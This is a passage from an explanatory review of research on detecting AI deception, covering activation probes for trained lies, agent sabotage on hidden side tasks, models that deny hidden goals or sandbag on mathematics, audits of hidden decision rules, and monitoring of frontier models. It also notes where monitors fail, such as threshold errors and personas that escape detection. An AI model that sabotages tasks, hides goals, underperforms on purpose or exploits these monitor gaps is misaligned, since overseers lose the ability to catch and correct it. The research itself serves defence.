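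The probe on the answer fell almost to chance on balanced accuracy but not on AUC. AUC depends only on whether lies score higher than honest answers, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold for flagging an answer. Cooney and colleagues chose thresholds that would flag 1% of ordinary answers. The trained lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, but these thresholds separated the two badly.

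A threshold error had inflated an earlier result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96% of prompted lies with a 1% false alarm rate. Their released code set the threshold from single tokens instead of whole responses, and when Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2%.

The 13 trained models are all based on two similar Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, so they can't show whether lies that models were trained to tell become easier to detect with size. The researchers also didn't train any of them to evade the detectors, although training can shape a model's activations so that monitors miss the behaviour they are meant to catch.

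### Catching sabotage by agents

A later study from the research organisation FAR.AI, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), had much better results with more training data and larger probes. The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether they contained a statement the model should know to be false. In most of the data, the evidence against the false statement was in the transcript itself, so they could use the same labels for every model.

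The researchers tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, the agent was also told to complete a hidden side task. After each action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answer "Yes" and then "No", and used the difference between the probe's two scores. Subtracting the scores removes the effect of anything about the situation that raises or lowers both equally.

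In tests on nine models from three families, almost every probe improved with model size within the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families, and probes did far worse on the smallest model in each than on the rest. The wording of the question also mattered more for small models. Changing it moved a probe's AUC by up to 33 points on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by at most 6 points on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more.

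The largest models may need more complex probes, however. On Kimi K3, averaging simple linear probes from several layers gave an AUC of 0.89, while two designs that combined information across layers and tokens reached 0.98. On the other larger models, all the designs scored within 0.05 of one another. A researcher using only linear probes could have concluded that Kimi K3 was harder to read, even though a better probe could find the information.

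The best probe also beat the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, with an AUC of 98.7% against 97.7% on one set of tasks and 98.0% against 97.6% on another. The gap looks small because AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that would produce far too many alarms. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the share of steps flagged after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher for one of the probes on the largest Qwen model than for Kimi K3 as a text monitor.

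This comparison favours the probes. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, while the agent's activations could reflect both. The strongest closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5, also blocked too many requests to serve as a fair baseline. The 1% threshold came from the test data, but in deployment an operator would have to set it in advance, which caused problems for the earlier detectors.

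Even a true false-alarm rate of 1% can be too high when sabotage is rare. Suppose an agent takes a million steps, of which 100 are sabotage, and a probe catches 90 of them. At that rate, the probe also flags about 10,000 harmless steps, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. A company would need either a second, more careful check on each alarm or a much lower false-alarm rate.

### Hidden goals and inactive beliefs

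Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The AUCs were between 90% and 99.7% on five of the eight, but lower on the two models that hide an assumption about the user's gender (81% and 83%) and much lower on one that deliberately underperforms in mathematics (63%).

This is a large improvement on the earlier AUC of 0.75, but reading activations may not be the main reason. A simpler method asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and used only its output probabilities to compare how likely it was to admit or deny lying. Its median AUC was 91.3%, against 90.8% for the probe. The choice of question may therefore have helped as much as the probe did. The researchers also kept only lies that a monitor could recognise from the model's reasoning, which may have removed the hardest cases.

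The eighth model steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with users on the free tier. When it denied having this goal to business customers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials, with 2% false alarms. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona active for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. Even a better probe could therefore miss the goal if testers query the model only as free users.

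Some text monitors would also have difficulty detecting certain false statements. Chinese models often repeat official positions on politically sensitive questions, and a monitor with similar training might accept those answers. The probes separated such falsehoods from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 98% on all but the smallest of six models.

### When a model won't explain itself

A probe needs labelled examples, so its user must already know what to look for. An auditor may instead have to work out what drives a model's decisions when the model's own explanation is missing or false. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether interpretability tools help auditors do this.

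One study fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules, each based on one to four of ten items of information. For instance, a model might break a safety policy only when oversight was low, logging was off and its estimate of the risk was above 70. Some models learned to explain the true rule, some learned no explanation, and the rest learned to explain a false rule based on other items.

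An auditing system built from GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 received ten decisions, inferred a rule and predicted further decisions. In some tests it also received the output of one tool. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation learned | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
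| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents chosen by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the explanation was true, asking the model worked best. When it was missing or false, only gradients and a related method, relevance patching, clearly helped, adding about 3 to 5 points. The benefit was larger with less evidence, and relevance patching raised accuracy by about 10 points when there were three decisions instead of ten.

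Zhong and colleagues looked at why most tools failed. They checked whether a tool's score for an item, such as the level of oversight, depended on which item it was or on whether the rule used it. Whether the rule used the item explained an additional 56% of the variation in scores from relevance patching, but only 2% for the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to intermediate activations. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which item it was, so the tool could show that the model represented the level of oversight, but not that oversight affected the decision.

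Using gradients combines elements of reading and intervening, because gradients estimate how the output would respond to a small change. They can therefore separate information the model uses from information it merely contains. But they can also miss redundant signals, as in Edin and colleagues' example of attention shifting between equally useful positions. A tool that measures use therefore has some of the problem with compensation that a probe avoids.

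The benefit was also modest compared with knowing what kind of rule to expect. A simple program that assumed the rules were decision trees and averaged the trees consistent with the ten decisions scored 78.5% when explanations were false, about the same as relevance patching. *Pando* tested only one small model, so it doesn't show whether size helps. Its rules were also simple and its ten items clearly labelled, so a real audit would probably be harder.

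### Monitoring the strongest models

AI companies have a growing reason to read models' activations, because the text models write may become less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to fully explain how models work and towards uses in current safety work. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly.

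*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A description that loses too much information leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative ones. Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The training doesn't directly reward accurate descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The findings show that the method can produce useful descriptions of a frontier model's activations, but not that these are more reliable than descriptions of a smaller model's activations.

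Simple probes take a smaller share of total compute as models grow. A linear probe on an activation with 8,192 dimensions needs about 8,000 multiplications per token, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 70 billion. Doubling a model's width doubles the compute for the probe but roughly quadruples the compute for the model. A text monitor, by contrast, runs a second language model over the transcript, and a company that wants the monitor to keep up may need a larger one each time it builds a stronger model.

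Some methods of reading a model's internals lose part of this advantage. If a probe relies on a follow-up question after every action, the monitored model has to process the extra text, which takes more compute in a larger model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both of their tools as copies of the model they want to read, so describing an activation in words means running another model of the same size.
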